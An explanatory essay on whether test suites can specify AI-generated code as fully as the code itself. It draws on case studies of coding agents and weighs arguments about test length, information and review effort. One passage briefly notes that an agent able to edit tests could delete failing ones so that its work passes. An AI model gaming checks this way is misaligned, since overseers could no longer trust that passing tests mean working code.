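# Can test suites specify AI-generated code as fully as the code itself, and at what cost in length and complexity?

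## What tests, specifications and observable behaviour are

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what it does. These inputs are nearly always a tiny fraction of those the program could receive in use. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a standard reference guide to software engineering, defines testing by a finite set of cases chosen from a domain that is usually infinite. Programmers have long compensated for this by also reading one another's code before it goes into use, which is called code review. But language models now write code far faster than anyone can read it, so some developers propose reviewing only the tests. How much they would lose depends on how much of a program's behaviour a set of tests can specify. Asking this precisely requires a few definitions and an example small enough to check by hand.

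### A late fee and six tests

Suppose a firm charges a fee on overdue invoices, and a function `late_fee` computes it from the number of days overdue. That number is a whole number from 0 to 65,535, the range that fits in sixteen bits. There is no fee up to day 30. The fee is 25 for days 31 to 60, 50 for days 61 to 90, and 100 after that. In the programming language Python, the body of the function takes four lines:

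```
if days <= 30: return 0
if days <= 60: return 25
if days <= 90: return 50
return 100
```

The computer tries the lines in order and stops at the first `return` it reaches. Here are six tests for the function:

```
late_fee(30) == 0
late_fee(31) == 25
late_fee(60) == 25
late_fee(61) == 50
late_fee(90) == 50
late_fee(91) == 100
```

Each line is a test case, which combines an input (or, in larger programs, a sequence of actions) with a check on what the program does. All the test cases kept for one program make up its test suite. These six are example tests, each of which fixes the answer for one input. They come in pairs, with one test on each side of the three points where the fee changes, because programmers most easily make mistakes there, such as writing `<` for `<=`. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do the same on a larger scale, testing the program at and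 beyond each of its limits. Whether six tests are enough to specify `late_fee` depends on which other programs they must rule out.

Testers call whatever decides that 25 is the right answer for day 31 the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a procedure that separates a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. In the six tests, the oracle is a stored answer that somebody copied from the firm's schedule of fees. It can also be a property, which is a rule that must hold for every input, such as "the fee never goes down as the days go up". Or it can be a reference program, an existing program whose outputs serve as the right answers for another one. For example, SQLite's developers run millions of queries through their own engine and four rival ones to see whether the answers agree. Where nothing else is available,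 the oracle is a person looking at the output.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The rule that fees never go down is complete, since the true schedule obeys it, but it is far from sound, since a function that never charges a fee obeys it too.

### What coverage and mutation testing measure

The most common measure of a test suite is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Line coverage counts the lines that run at least once. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, so a condition such as `days <= 30` is fully covered only when one test makes it true and another makes it false. The two measures can differ widely even in four lines of code. The single call `late_fee(91)` gives 100% line coverage, because all three conditions are false and execution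 continues to the last line. But it reaches only three of the six branch outcomes. Reaching all six takes four calls, one in each fee band.

Line and branch coverage don't show whether a test checks the function's answers. Calling the function on days 15, 45, 75 and 200 and discarding the results gives 100% on both, even if every fee is wrong. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, make this point about tests written by language models, and their experiment supports it. They had ten model configurations write tests for 100 Python classes under four different prompts. Coverage was at or near its maximum for every combination, so it was almost useless for telling the better suites from the worse.

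With the checks restored on those four calls, the suite compares each result with the right fee, and coverage stays at 100%. But if the second line of the function contains `< 60` where it should contain `<= 60`, a customer on day 60 pays 50 instead of 25, and all four tests still pass.

Mutation testing exposes gaps of this kind. A tool plants small faults in the program, one at a time, reruns the suite after each, and counts how many faults make at least one test fail. The six tests above catch the `< 60` fault, at day 60. SQLite's version works on the compiled program. A script changes each branch instruction in turn so that the program always jumps or never does, and checks that the suite detects the change. In the experiment by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, suites from the ten configurations caught between 90.2% and 96.2% of the planted faults, counting only the classes on which the suites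 ran properly. Such a score is much better evidence than coverage, but it measures only how well the suite catches small edits to one existing program. Someone who writes the function from scratch with a different design can make mistakes that no small edit would produce.

### A specification as a set of programs

A specification is any statement that some programs satisfy and others do not. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2023), a reading for a course on software construction, represents each program as a point in the space of all possible functions, and each specification as a region containing the programs that satisfy it. Ernst's *Comparing procedure specifications*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, uses a grid to compare five specifications against five one-line programs. Leaving aside numbers too big for the machine, four of the five programs satisfy the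 specification "returns an integer at least as large as its argument", including one that adds 5 to its argument and one that squares it. Doubling fails because twice −3 is less than −3. If the result must also be non-negative, the program that adds 5 fails too, since it turns −10 into −5. One specification is stronger than another when the set of programs that satisfy it is smaller.

A test suite is a specification in this sense. *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), from the formal methods newsletter Computer Things, withdraws the writer's earlier claim that tests are not specifications and argues that they are insufficient ones. Its example is a function `Max` with a single test, that the largest of 1, 3 and 2 is 3. A program that returns the greatest distance from zero also passes this test, but given −5 and 2 it returns 5 instead of 2.

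Let *T* be a test suite and *S*(*T*) the set of all programs that pass every test in *T*. With no tests, *S*(*T*) contains every program. Adding a test can only shrink the set, by removing the programs that fail it. The test on day 31 removes every program that charges something other than 25 on that day, including those that are right on every other day.

The tests in *T* specify a program as fully as its code does if all the programs in *S*(*T*) behave alike from outside, so that it makes no difference to a user which one is running. *S*(*T*) will still contain more than one program, because there are always many ways to write the same thing. For example, one could replace the body of `late_fee` with a table of 65,536 stored fees, or check the bands from the top down, and no customer's fee would change.

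Preconditions complicate this slightly. `late_fee` takes whole days from 0 to 65,535, and its specification allows any behaviour for other inputs, such as −1 or the word "forty". Programs in the set may therefore differ on those inputs. A specification can also leave behaviour open deliberately. MIT's main example is a function that finds the position of a value in a list, on the condition that the value is there. One program searches from the front and another from the back. When looking for 7 in the list 7, 4, 7, the first returns position 0 and the second returns position 2. Both satisfy the specification, which requires only that a 7 be at the position returned. Whoever maintains the function can switch from one program to the other, so users should not rely on either. Tests can specify too much as well as too little. An example test with the stored answer 0 would rule out the second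 program, perhaps only because of how the first happened to work.

### What counts as observable

Observable behaviour, in the wide sense, is everything a user or another program can detect without looking at the code: outputs, errors, timing, and side effects such as a changed file. Internal structure is the rest, such as variable names, the order of conditions, or the choice between a table and a chain of `if` statements. Programmers rely on this division when they refactor. *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines refactoring as changing a program's internal structure without changing its observable behaviour. The Computer Things newsletter does not count a test as a specification if programmers have to rewrite it whenever they refactor, because such a test describes the program's internal structure rather than a requirement.

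Definitions of observable behaviour vary widely. The programming language C has a narrow one. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a machine can run, may transform a C program in any way that leaves its observable behaviour unchanged. According to cppreference's *As-if rule*, this behaviour consists mainly of the contents of files when the program ends, the prompts it shows to a user, and access to certain specially marked variables. Speed is not included, so compilers are free to make programs faster, which is the purpose of most such transformations. Barr and colleagues use a much broader definition, in which an observation is anything a tester can discern and give a meaning to, including the state of a database, the time a program takes, the power it consumes and the heat it gives off. Under a definition that broad, almost any non-trivial change to code risks changing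 something observable, as an objector points out in The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring*.

One of the faults planted in SQLite falls between the two cases. SQLite speeds up its search for table names with a hash function, which turns each name into a number so that the names are spread over many short lists. The fault makes the function return 0 for every name, which puts all the names in a single list. The search gets slower, but every query still returns the correct answer. The faulty and correct programs are therefore equivalent if only answers are observable, but not if time is observable too, in which case a suite that checks only answers still accepts both. Whether tests can specify as much as code thus depends partly on the tests and partly on which behaviour one chooses to count as observable.

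### How coding agents write code

A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it act on a computer. Willison's *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, a guide for programmers who work with coding agents, defines agents in general as things that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal"; a coding agent is one whose tools include running code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to edit a file or run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

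Tests fit into this loop because the model can read their results. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of its agent Claude Code, advises giving the agent a check it can run, so that it can read the result and keep revising its work until the check passes. A user can also set up a script that blocks the agent from finishing until then, although Claude Code overrides the script after eight blocks in a row. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) traces a run in which Codex was updating a project's tests. The agent ran the full suite, found two failures in a part of the project it had not looked at, patched them, and stopped once everything passed with adequate coverage. This process could not reveal outdated tests that still passed.

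The loop is a search that may end at any program in *S*(*T*). Which one it ends at depends on the request, the existing code and the model's tendencies, not on the tests. If the agent can edit the tests, they constrain it even less, since deleting a failing test enlarges the set. For that reason, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends blocking changes to test files while the agent is fixing code. Researchers who want an independent check grade the finished code with hidden tests, which the model does not see while it writes the code.

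The search is also very easy to run again. Willison says in *Writing code is cheap now* that producing new code is now almost free, though producing good code, and knowing that it works, is not. An agent can replace a whole file where a person would have changed a line. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a short function with a one-line bug. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and changing how missing values were handled. The one-line repair and the 60-line one pass the same five tests.

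That case is probably not typical. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful agent patches on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real repair tasks in Python. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. The researchers also undid the code changes block by block and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, against about 14% in the developers' own patches, so agents are not obviously worse than people on this measure. More relevant here, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks that they probed changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on some nearby input, even though the tests passed with or without them.

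The amount of AI-generated code is growing. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 13,000 real working sessions. In 37% of them, agents wrote virtually all of the code that developers kept. Anthropic's guide warns that if the agent has no check it can run, a person must check all of its output and becomes the bottleneck. With a good check, the guide still has a human approve each change, but that person can concentrate on intent and risk. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues in its subtitle that coding agents supersede human inspection.

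A reviewer who reads the code learns what the agent's current program does, while one who reads the tests learns what will stay true after the next rewrite, provided the tests don't change. `late_fee` has four lines of code and six one-line tests. Anyone can work out the fee on day 5,000 from the code, but a reviewer with only the tests has to trust that a program that passes all six also gets day 5,000 right. Critics of the proposal reply that a suite that made such trust unnecessary would be longer and harder to read than the code.

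## The view that only the code says everything

Around 21 February 2026, programmers on the forum Hacker News were arguing over whether anyone still needs to read code written by a language model. One proposed that a person review the model's tests, to make sure they test for the right thing, and accept the risk of not checking anything else. If the tests weren't good enough, the model could write better ones. Another replied that the reviewer should just read the code. This programmer argued that tests covering everything the program does would be at least as complicated as the code, and almost certainly much more so, so reading them wouldn't be much easier, and that anything the tests left out would be liable to change every time the AI did any work. Someone in the discussion also guessed that tests for everything an outside observer could notice would be 100 times as long as the code.

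### The dilemma as a list of premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. A test suite either fixes all of a program's observable behaviour or leaves some of it open.
2. A suite that fixes all of it is at least as complicated as the code.
3. If a suite is at least as complicated as the code, it is no easier to review.
4. If a suite leaves some behaviour open, that behaviour is liable to change whenever a model works on the code.
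5. Some of these changes matter to users.

Anyone who reviews only the tests therefore either does as much work as a code reviewer or accepts changes that users will mind.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is partly mathematical and partly a matter of counting lines in real projects. The others are empirical, and concern how people read (3), what models do (4) and what users care about (5). Premise 4 is also partly logical, because if two programs pass the same suite but behave differently, a rewrite can replace one with the other and no test will fail. How often that happens is an empirical question, but the unneeded agent edits that Goel and colleagues probed suggest that it isn't rare.

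Another weakness in the argument is that reading the code solves the problem only for the current version. If untested behaviour can change whenever the model edits the code, somebody has to read every change for as long as the program is in use. So the dilemma is a reason to read code continually, which is the work people hoped to avoid.

### The comparison with compilers

Defenders of reading code argue, with good reason, that programmers could stop reading machine code because the source code already fixed what the machine code had to do. This is their answer to people who would leave the source code unread too, and who often point out that hardly anyone reads a compiler's output. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that when a programmer writes `result = x + y` in Python, the language guarantees that an addition happens. The software that runs the program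 may change how it adds, but if it did something else, programmers would call that a bug in Python. The same guarantee held as programmers moved from assembly language to C and then to Python and Rust. To stop reading the source code as well, they would need something else that fixes the program's behaviour equally well.

A prompt doesn't do this, and making models more predictable would not be enough. In the Hacker News discussion of fragmede's *Are compilers deterministic?* (2026), one participant suggested fixing the random numbers a model uses, so that the same prompt always gives the same program, but added that this would barely touch the problems people complain of. Another pointed out that a compiler could be deterministic and still produce radically different code depending on the spaces between words, and nobody would want to use it. A third, sarchertech, called the real issue "prompt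 instability", meaning that changing one word of the prompt makes the model write a drastically different program. Until someone solves that, sarchertech argued, developers can't store the prompt and forget about the code.

Supporters of tests reply that tests make up for the instability. In the earlier discussion, one of them imagined a program that must send a digit through a gate, which accepts only 0 to 9 sent within a time limit, and asked how the result could still be unpredictable. If any digit will do, the variation doesn't matter. But a program that sends 3 today and 8 after tomorrow's rewrite passes the gate both times, and a user who had come to depend on the 3 would notice. The supporter's answer was to add more tests for whatever people care about, and to accept that good is usually good enough. This answer rejects the demand for completeness. Hillel Wayne rejects it too, in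 his reply to a later version of the argument, where he says that a specification need only be good enough.

Source code doesn't fully specify a program's behaviour either. Trail of Bits mentions cryptographic code as a rare case where a high-level language can fail to carry over what the programmer meant, because such code must take the same amount of time on every input. A participant in the discussion that fragmede started added that older Intel-type processors sometimes did fractional arithmetic at 80 bits of precision when the source code asked for 32 or 64. If observable behaviour includes timing and the last decimal place, source code is an incomplete specification too, and a fair comparison between tests and code has to count the same behaviour for both.

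### Gonzalez on specifications as disguised code

Gabriella Gonzalez made a broader version of the argument in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, a March 2026 essay on the blog Haskell for all. The essay is about written specifications in general and mentions tests only in passing. Gonzalez disputes the belief that a specification is simpler than the corresponding code. She argues that a specification precise enough to reliably generate a working program becomes code or something very like it.

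Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that takes tasks from a project's issue tracker and hands them to coding agents. OpenAI published it with a specification document, and invites users to have their own agent build Symphony from that document in any programming language. Gonzalez finds that much of the document amounts to code. One part lists the fields of a database record with their types. Another gives the number of free slots as a formula, the maximum number of agents minus the number running, or zero if that is negative. The document also repeats its settings in a summary, which it calls "intentionally redundant", so that a coding agent can implement them quickly. It gives a startup procedure in pseudocode, with function names and an `if` statement.

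Gonzalez then followed the instructions and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she had to prompt Claude to fix. The program still didn't work once the error messages had gone. When she gave it a sample task, creating a blank repository (a folder whose history the version-control tool Git tracks), the agent ran silently and made no progress. She anticipates the objection that a more common language would have gone better, and replies that trouble with Haskell would suggest that agents can't reliably generalise beyond their training data.

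Her other example is YAML, a text format that many programs use for their settings. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a suite of conformance tests, yet by her account the vast majority of YAML implementations don't fully conform to it.

Gonzalez explains this by citing Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, who doubted that people would find it easier to instruct machines in ordinary language. Dijkstra drew on the history of mathematics, arguing that Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that progress came with the formal symbols of Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz. Gonzalez concludes that programmers can't avoid being precise, and can only move the precision into a different kind of document.

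Some programmers already treat the code as the specification. In the Hacker News thread under signa11's post of *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, somebody who was designing a programming language commented that people keep asking for a specification of it, and that the answer is always the compiler's source code. This settles every question about what the language does, but it also means that the compiler can't have a bug, because whatever it does is right by definition. A reader on Lobsters, another programmers' forum, raised this difficulty in the thread under Gabriella439's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*. Arguing against the essay, the reader quoted Dijkstra's view that a solid product consists of a program, a functional specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The reader argued that nobody can make any claim about whether the code is correct unless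 the specification is separate from it.

Dijkstra's argument from the history of mathematics is also weak against tests, because he was objecting to ordinary language. Test suites are usually written in a programming language, and a computer can run them.

### What the Symphony trial can show

Gonzalez puts the Symphony specification at one sixth the size of OpenAI's version of the program, which is written in the language Elixir. A reader in Gabriella439's thread counted 3,388 lines of documents and 16,063 lines of Elixir, or about a fifth, though that count seems to include every document in the project. Gonzalez argues that the specification is too short to work, and that adding to it would end as in Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers drew a map as large as the empire itself. But by Gonzalez's figure, the specification could grow to five times its length and still be shorter than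 the Elixir code. The trial doesn't show how much longer a working specification would need to be.

It is also unclear whether missing detail caused the failure. The specification may have left out something essential, so that the Haskell program met it and still didn't work. Or Claude may have failed to follow the specification, in which case a longer one might not have helped. The essay doesn't say which happened, and only an omission would support the claim that specifications must grow until they become code. The evidence also comes from a single project in one language, built with the tools of March 2026. Stronger evidence would require repeated builds in several languages, with each bug traced either to a gap in the specification or to a mistake in following it.

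The YAML example has the same ambiguity. It is the most relevant to the question about tests because YAML has a conformance suite. But if an implementation fails the suite, the tests can detect its errors, and its developers have either not run them or not bothered to pass them all. Such failures are good evidence that people often ignore specifications. The example would be evidence against the power of tests only if an implementation passed the whole suite and still read some YAML files wrongly.

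I therefore put more weight on the passages Gonzalez quotes than on the failed build. They show that a specification written for an agent can come to resemble code even when its purpose is to replace code. Readers in Gabriella439's thread gave opposing examples. One had an agent build a prototype from a detailed specification and, after cleaning up the result, found the code shorter than the specification. Another cited the JavaScript specification, which is so detailed that two projects have tried, with some success, to derive a working interpreter from it. Yet it is simpler than production engines such as V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. For instance, it doesn't cover how to reclaim unused memory, which a production engine has to do well. The same reader conceded that nobody could derive a production engine from the specification alone.

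### Length, information and reading effort

"At least as complicated as the code" can mean, among other things, that the tests are as long, contain as much information, or take as much effort to read.

The guess of 100 times refers to length. A suite of example tests that covers every permitted input of `late_fee`, the four-line function from the previous section, has 65,536 lines. That is over 16,000 times as long as the code, so 100 was a very low guess for this case. But tests can also state properties, and four of these would be enough to specify `late_fee`, beginning with "for every day from 0 to 30, the fee is 0". They are no longer than the code, although they more or less repeat it, as Gonzalez would expect.

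For other programs, a complete set of properties is much shorter than the code. If a program sorts whole numbers, every output is fixed by requiring that it be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before. This holds however many lines of code it takes to make the sorting fast. Scholars' Lab's *why do we trust automated tests* argues that it is usually easier to formalise what code should do than how it should do it, and that the most valuable tests are trivial to write and check very complex code. thoughtbot's *Non-Test Code is Trivial* comes to the opposite conclusion about a search page with many options, whose tests "must be necessarily more" complicated than the search code. Both can be right, because the complexity of a fast sorting program is mostly hidden from its users, while each option on a search page is visible to them and has to be tested.

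One way to measure the information in a text is by the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct it. By this measure the 65,536 tests contain hardly more information than the four lines of `late_fee`, because a short program could print them all. For information measured this way, premise 2 is close to a theorem. Suppose that a suite accepts exactly one output for every input. A computer could then recover the program's behaviour from the suite by trying possible outputs for each input until one passes. So the suite must contain at least as much information as the behaviour, apart from a small fixed amount for the search procedure. It needn't contain as much as the code, which also records how the program gets its answers. The supporter of tests in the February discussion granted the point about information but asked why anyone should care about it if the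 program works.

Reading effort is what matters to a reviewer. Symphony's specification has a rule for how long to wait before retrying a failed task. With the default limit filled in, the wait in milliseconds is `min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), 300000)`. Six example tests could list the first six waits as 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 300 seconds. The tests are longer than the formula and contain less information, because they don't specify the seventh wait. But a manager who has never programmed could quickly tell from them whether the waits are acceptable, and might not understand the formula. The full suite for `late_fee` takes more effort to read than the code, because although each line is trivial to check, there are too many for anyone to read them all.

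The dilemma works only if "complicated" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. The near-proof that complete tests must match the program is about information, whereas the claim that reviewing them saves no work is about reading effort. The retry rule shows that the two need not match, at least for incomplete tests. Defenders of the argument would have to show that tests with as much information as the program's behaviour also take people as long to check as the code.

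## The view that tests can replace the code as the source

Some programmers accept that tests leave some behaviour unspecified but propose treating them as the source anyway. Doug Turnbull, who teaches a course on building search software with agents, argues in *The tests are the code now* (March 2026) that agents "compile" programs from tests. In his account, the programmer focuses carefully on the tests, and the code becomes like a compiled binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces and hardly anyone opens.

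### Turnbull's argument

Turnbull credits much of the recent progress in AI coding to stricter feedback from tests and similar checks, not only to better models. He thinks that a model given only a prompt writes a plausible program that is about 90% correct. The programmer doesn't have to explain what a login screen should do, for example, because the model has a reasonable default. But eventually the programmer cares about a detail that the model got wrong, adds a test for it, and has the agent revise the code until the test passes. On this account, an agent fails because a test is missing.

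Turnbull compares the result to legacy code, which programmers inherit from others and prefer not to deal with directly. They test such code from the outside, starting with the behaviour that matters most, and may never get to the rest. He therefore doesn't need a complete test suite. He mainly rejects the dilemma's fifth premise, that changes in untested behaviour matter to users.

Legacy code is a good precedent for leaving code unread but a poor one for regenerating it, because inherited code stays the same until somebody changes it. If a company has run the same payroll program for ten years, its staff have probably noticed most of the errors that matter, including those no test would catch. If an agent rewrites the program, they can no longer rely on that experience, because the new code may have different errors.

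A developer who blogs as hannomalie had made a similar case in June 2025. In *Tests (and reviews) in the age of AI*, hannomalie (2025) wants black-box tests, which use a program only from outside, so that an agent can reorganise the code without changing the tests that check its work. hannomalie agrees with Turnbull that if the tests miss a bug, they were insufficient. That rule is sensible after someone finds a bug, but no one can use it beforehand to judge whether a suite is good enough, since any bug will count as a missing test. hannomalie also admits the risk that people who never change the code will lose the ability to do so.

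### whenwords, a library with no code

In January 2026, Drew Breunig released whenwords, a software library that contains no code (*All You Need is Specs?*, 2026). It specifies five functions that convert between timestamps and readable phrases such as "3 hours ago". Breunig supplies a specification of about 500 lines, a file of test cases, and a short prompt. The user pastes the prompt into a coding agent and names a programming language. The agent reads the specification, turns the test cases into a test file for that language, and writes the functions, rerunning the tests until they all pass.

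The installation notes for whenwords count 125 test cases: 36 for the function that produces phrases like "3 hours ago", and 89 for the other four. Here are two of the 36, without their names, which just repeat the output:

```
input: { timestamp: 1704049200, reference: 1704067200 }
output: "5 hours ago"

input: { timestamp: 1703991600, reference: 1704067200 }
output: "21 hours ago"
```

The timestamps count seconds from the start of 1970. The first pair are 18,000 seconds (five hours) apart, and the second pair are 75,600 seconds (21 hours) apart. The second case is near a boundary, like the tests for `late_fee`. According to the documentation of a Ruby version on The Ruby Toolbox, the phrase becomes "1 day ago" at 22 hours. The documentation's table ends one row at 21 hours and starts the next at 22, so it doesn't show which phrase to use for 21 hours and 40 minutes. An implementer needs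 either the rounding rule in the specification or a test that falls in the gap.

Claude built whenwords at the first attempt in every language Breunig tried: Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash. He also made a version out of Excel formulas. In the Hacker News thread that ulrischa started, a programmer reported that GLM-4.7, a downloadable model, also built it at the first attempt. The test run showed 123 passes, but the counts per function in the agent's summary add up to 117. The discrepancy may be harmless, but the agent writes the code that loads and runs the tests, so anyone relying on the tests has to check that code too.

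Another participant in the thread, roxolotl, objected that the specification takes 497 lines and the tests about 500 more, and that the code would probably be shorter. This is plausible for a single language, and it fits the critics' claim about length. But Breunig's thousand lines apply to every language, and nobody has to translate the test cases.

whenwords is weaker evidence for Turnbull's view than its success suggests. The agents had a detailed specification as well as the tests, and since many existing libraries do the same job, they had probably seen similar code in training. Breunig also reports only that each version passes. To find out whether the tests and specification fix the library's behaviour, one could run all the versions on a million random timestamps and count how often they disagree.

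### Where Breunig still wants code

Breunig himself called the project silly, and listed five cases where he would want a library with real code.

Performance is one thing that tests can't ensure if they check only a program's output. For example, an agent could try to build a browser from public standards, which describe in great detail how a browser should treat a web page. But Breunig also wants to open hundreds of tabs without the browser running out of memory.

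Testing also gets complicated when a specification replaces the code. Suppose somebody adds a line to the whenwords specification to prevent a bug in the Elixir version. The line might lead an agent to build the Ruby version differently, and the only way to find out is to build it again. Breunig imagines checking each change with four coding agents and 20 languages, which would mean 80 builds. For a database like SQLite, each build would need tens of thousands of tests. Even if one generated program passes, the next one generated from the same text might not.

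Support is also difficult because the supplier can't easily reproduce a customer's bug if every customer has generated a different program. A bug that only one customer sees comes from something specific to that customer's program, which the shared tests don't cover.

Updates matter most for security. When the developers of a web server find a vulnerability, they can send everyone the same fix. The supplier of a library without code can only add a test or a line of specification, which doesn't fix the programs customers have already generated. Those customers would have to generate their programs again and accept whatever else changed.

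Breunig's last case is community, where many people use the same code, run into strange inputs, fix the resulting bugs and save the fixes for everyone. This limits what tests can cover, because somebody has to discover a problem before anyone can write a test for it. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) similarly describes production compilers as the work of a software community, not just pieces of code.

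Two months later, Breunig (2026) told a conference that he had been wrong to see specifications and tests as just the input and code as just the output. He now thinks that writing the code forces unforeseen decisions, which then have to go back into the specification and tests. Users had already improved whenwords in this way, for instance by pointing out a test whose expected answer contradicted the specification's rounding rule. He now describes libraries without code as toys because they are unproven.

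### Projects built against existing test suites

The larger projects Breunig surveyed all relied on big existing test suites. HTML parsing is a particularly good example. A parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of elements, and the HTML standard prescribes the right tree even for badly broken pages. The html5lib-tests collection contains thousands of such cases.

Stenström (2025), in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, had agents write a Python parser against this collection over a couple of months of his spare time. An early version passed fewer than 1% of the tests, and the released version, about 3,000 lines long, passes all of them. Stenström read the code as the agents added it but didn't understand all the algorithms, and he says he still doesn't know HTML5 properly. An agent also rewrote part of the parser as 690 lines of Rust, a language he doesn't know. That part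 passed its tests, but he later discarded it because it was too slow.

He then did something close to an experiment on Turnbull's idea. A coverage tool showed that the tests never executed large parts of the parser. Stenström reasoned that the tests covered everything important, so the agent could delete the rest. The code that builds the tree shrank from 786 lines to 453 and ran faster. Worried that he had removed too much, he had the agent write a program that generates random broken pages, and some of these crashed the parser. The agent fixed the crashes and added tests for them, and the parser then processed three million generated pages without crashing. Stenström doesn't say whether the deletions caused the crashes, but the parser had passed every test in a very thorough suite and still crashed on inputs outside it.

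Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, read much less. He reviewed the agent's plan, asked for one extra milestone, and followed the list of changes on his phone while decorating a Christmas tree. After about four hours and eight prompts, he had a 9,000-line JavaScript library and a suite of 9,200 tests. The library passed all the tests apart from a few it skipped. The agent could also read Stenström's Python, so it had a working program to copy. Willison left open what it would take to trust such code in production.

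Kling (2026) went further in checking a port of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine. Kling had agents translate about 25,000 lines into Rust and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, which it did across more than 65,000 tests. But Kling also steered the work with hundreds of small prompts and had other models review the result repeatedly, so the code was not treated as a black box.

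The project Nicholas Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* came closer to Turnbull's picture. In early 2026 he left 16 agents to write a C compiler and put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. The 100,000-line compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build Linux. When the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. His harness compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so a failure pointed to the files the new compiler had handled.

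One of the remaining failures is a counterexample to the claim that agents fail because a test is missing. To start Linux on an ordinary PC, the compiler must produce code no larger than 32 kilobytes for one step. Carlini knew the limit, but the agents' version came to over 60 kilobytes, and they fell back on GCC for that step. Missing tests could also explain a different failure, reported in *An LLM generated C compiler* (Jones, 2026). The compiler handled correct programs well but was very poor at detecting incorrect ones. Jones blames the training data, which contains few such errors, but a test suite of only valid programs would leave the same gap.

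For ordinary users, such gaps matter most when they affect security. In February 2026 the internet company Cloudflare used agents to rebuild Next.js, a framework for making websites, in a week. According to InfoQ (2026), the developer merged code when it passed a suite of more than 2,000 tests. Cloudflare called the result experimental. PentesterLab (2026) reports that within days the security team at Vercel, the company behind Next.js, had found seven vulnerabilities in the new version, two of them critical. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) explains that the tests mostly checked that features worked, whereas vulnerabilities lie in "the stuff nobody wrote a test for". This is good evidence for the critics' fifth premise, at least for software exposed to attackers.

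### Why a compiler's output can go unread

A compiler also chooses among many acceptable programs, but they all behave the same wherever the language defines the behavior. The programs in *S*(*T*), the set that passes a test suite, only have to agree on what the tests check. An article in Communications of the ACM therefore classifies generating code from specifications as program synthesis, the search for any program that meets given constraints. Compilation, by contrast, starts from code that is already fully specified.

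Keles argues that this difference would remain even if models stopped making mistakes. A C programmer who allocates memory gives up control over its location, but can rely on getting a block of at least the requested size or a clear sign of failure. A person who asks a model for a note-taking app has no such contract and could receive any of a billion reasonable apps. Keles adds that models do very well when robust tests back up a well-specified goal. So tests can supply part of the missing contract, and how much control the programmer gives up depends on how good the tests are.

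In an example from Trail of Bits, three leading models translated a C function that adds 1 to an integer into the obvious Python. A test that 5 becomes 6 passes in both languages. But if the number is already the largest that C's integer type can hold, the result is undefined in C, while Python returns a larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning, although C permits any behaviour in that case, including Python's. The translation would break the program only if its author relied on how a particular compiler handled that case, and neither the source code nor the test records that.

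*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) measures how reliably agents can rebuild real code from a description. For each of 72 coding sessions at Meta, a model wrote a specification from the conversation and the resulting code change. The specification was typically a small fraction of the code's length. A separate agent then rebuilt the change from the specification, without seeing the conversation or the original code. The researchers could grade 68 of the rebuilds, and 37 of those passed all three checks: the session's tests, a list of required behaviours, and a model's comparison with the original. Paltenghi and Chandra hope that specifications will become the record from which code is compiled, but this success rate is far too low for a compiler. It is low partly because the third check favours rebuilds that resemble the original code.

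Some of their results support Turnbull. When two rebuilds from the same specification both failed, their code was almost as similar as when both passed. Paltenghi and Chandra infer that gaps in a specification lead agents to the same wrong solution, which fits the idea that failures come from missing requirements. The similarity also suggests that a model fills such gaps in fairly consistent ways, so unspecified behaviour may change less between rewrites than critics fear. But the same model wrote all the rebuilds, and similar code can still behave differently.

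The tests from these sessions were much less useful than a conformance suite. When the researchers ran them on the code as it stood before each change, they passed in 58% of the tasks, often because they only checked that the project could be built. An agent that only had to pass the tests could therefore have left the code unchanged in most of these sessions. The unchanged code did not satisfy the list of required behaviours in any of the tasks.

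## The view that a specification need only be good enough

Gonzalez's essay on Haskell for all expands a comic strip whose joke is that a specification precise enough to generate a program is already called code. Hillel Wayne, who writes the newsletter Computer Things, answers the same strip in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. He argues that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, while code is one program in that set, so the two differ whenever the set has more than one member. A specification only has to exclude the programs that would disappoint the person asking, even if that leaves more than one.

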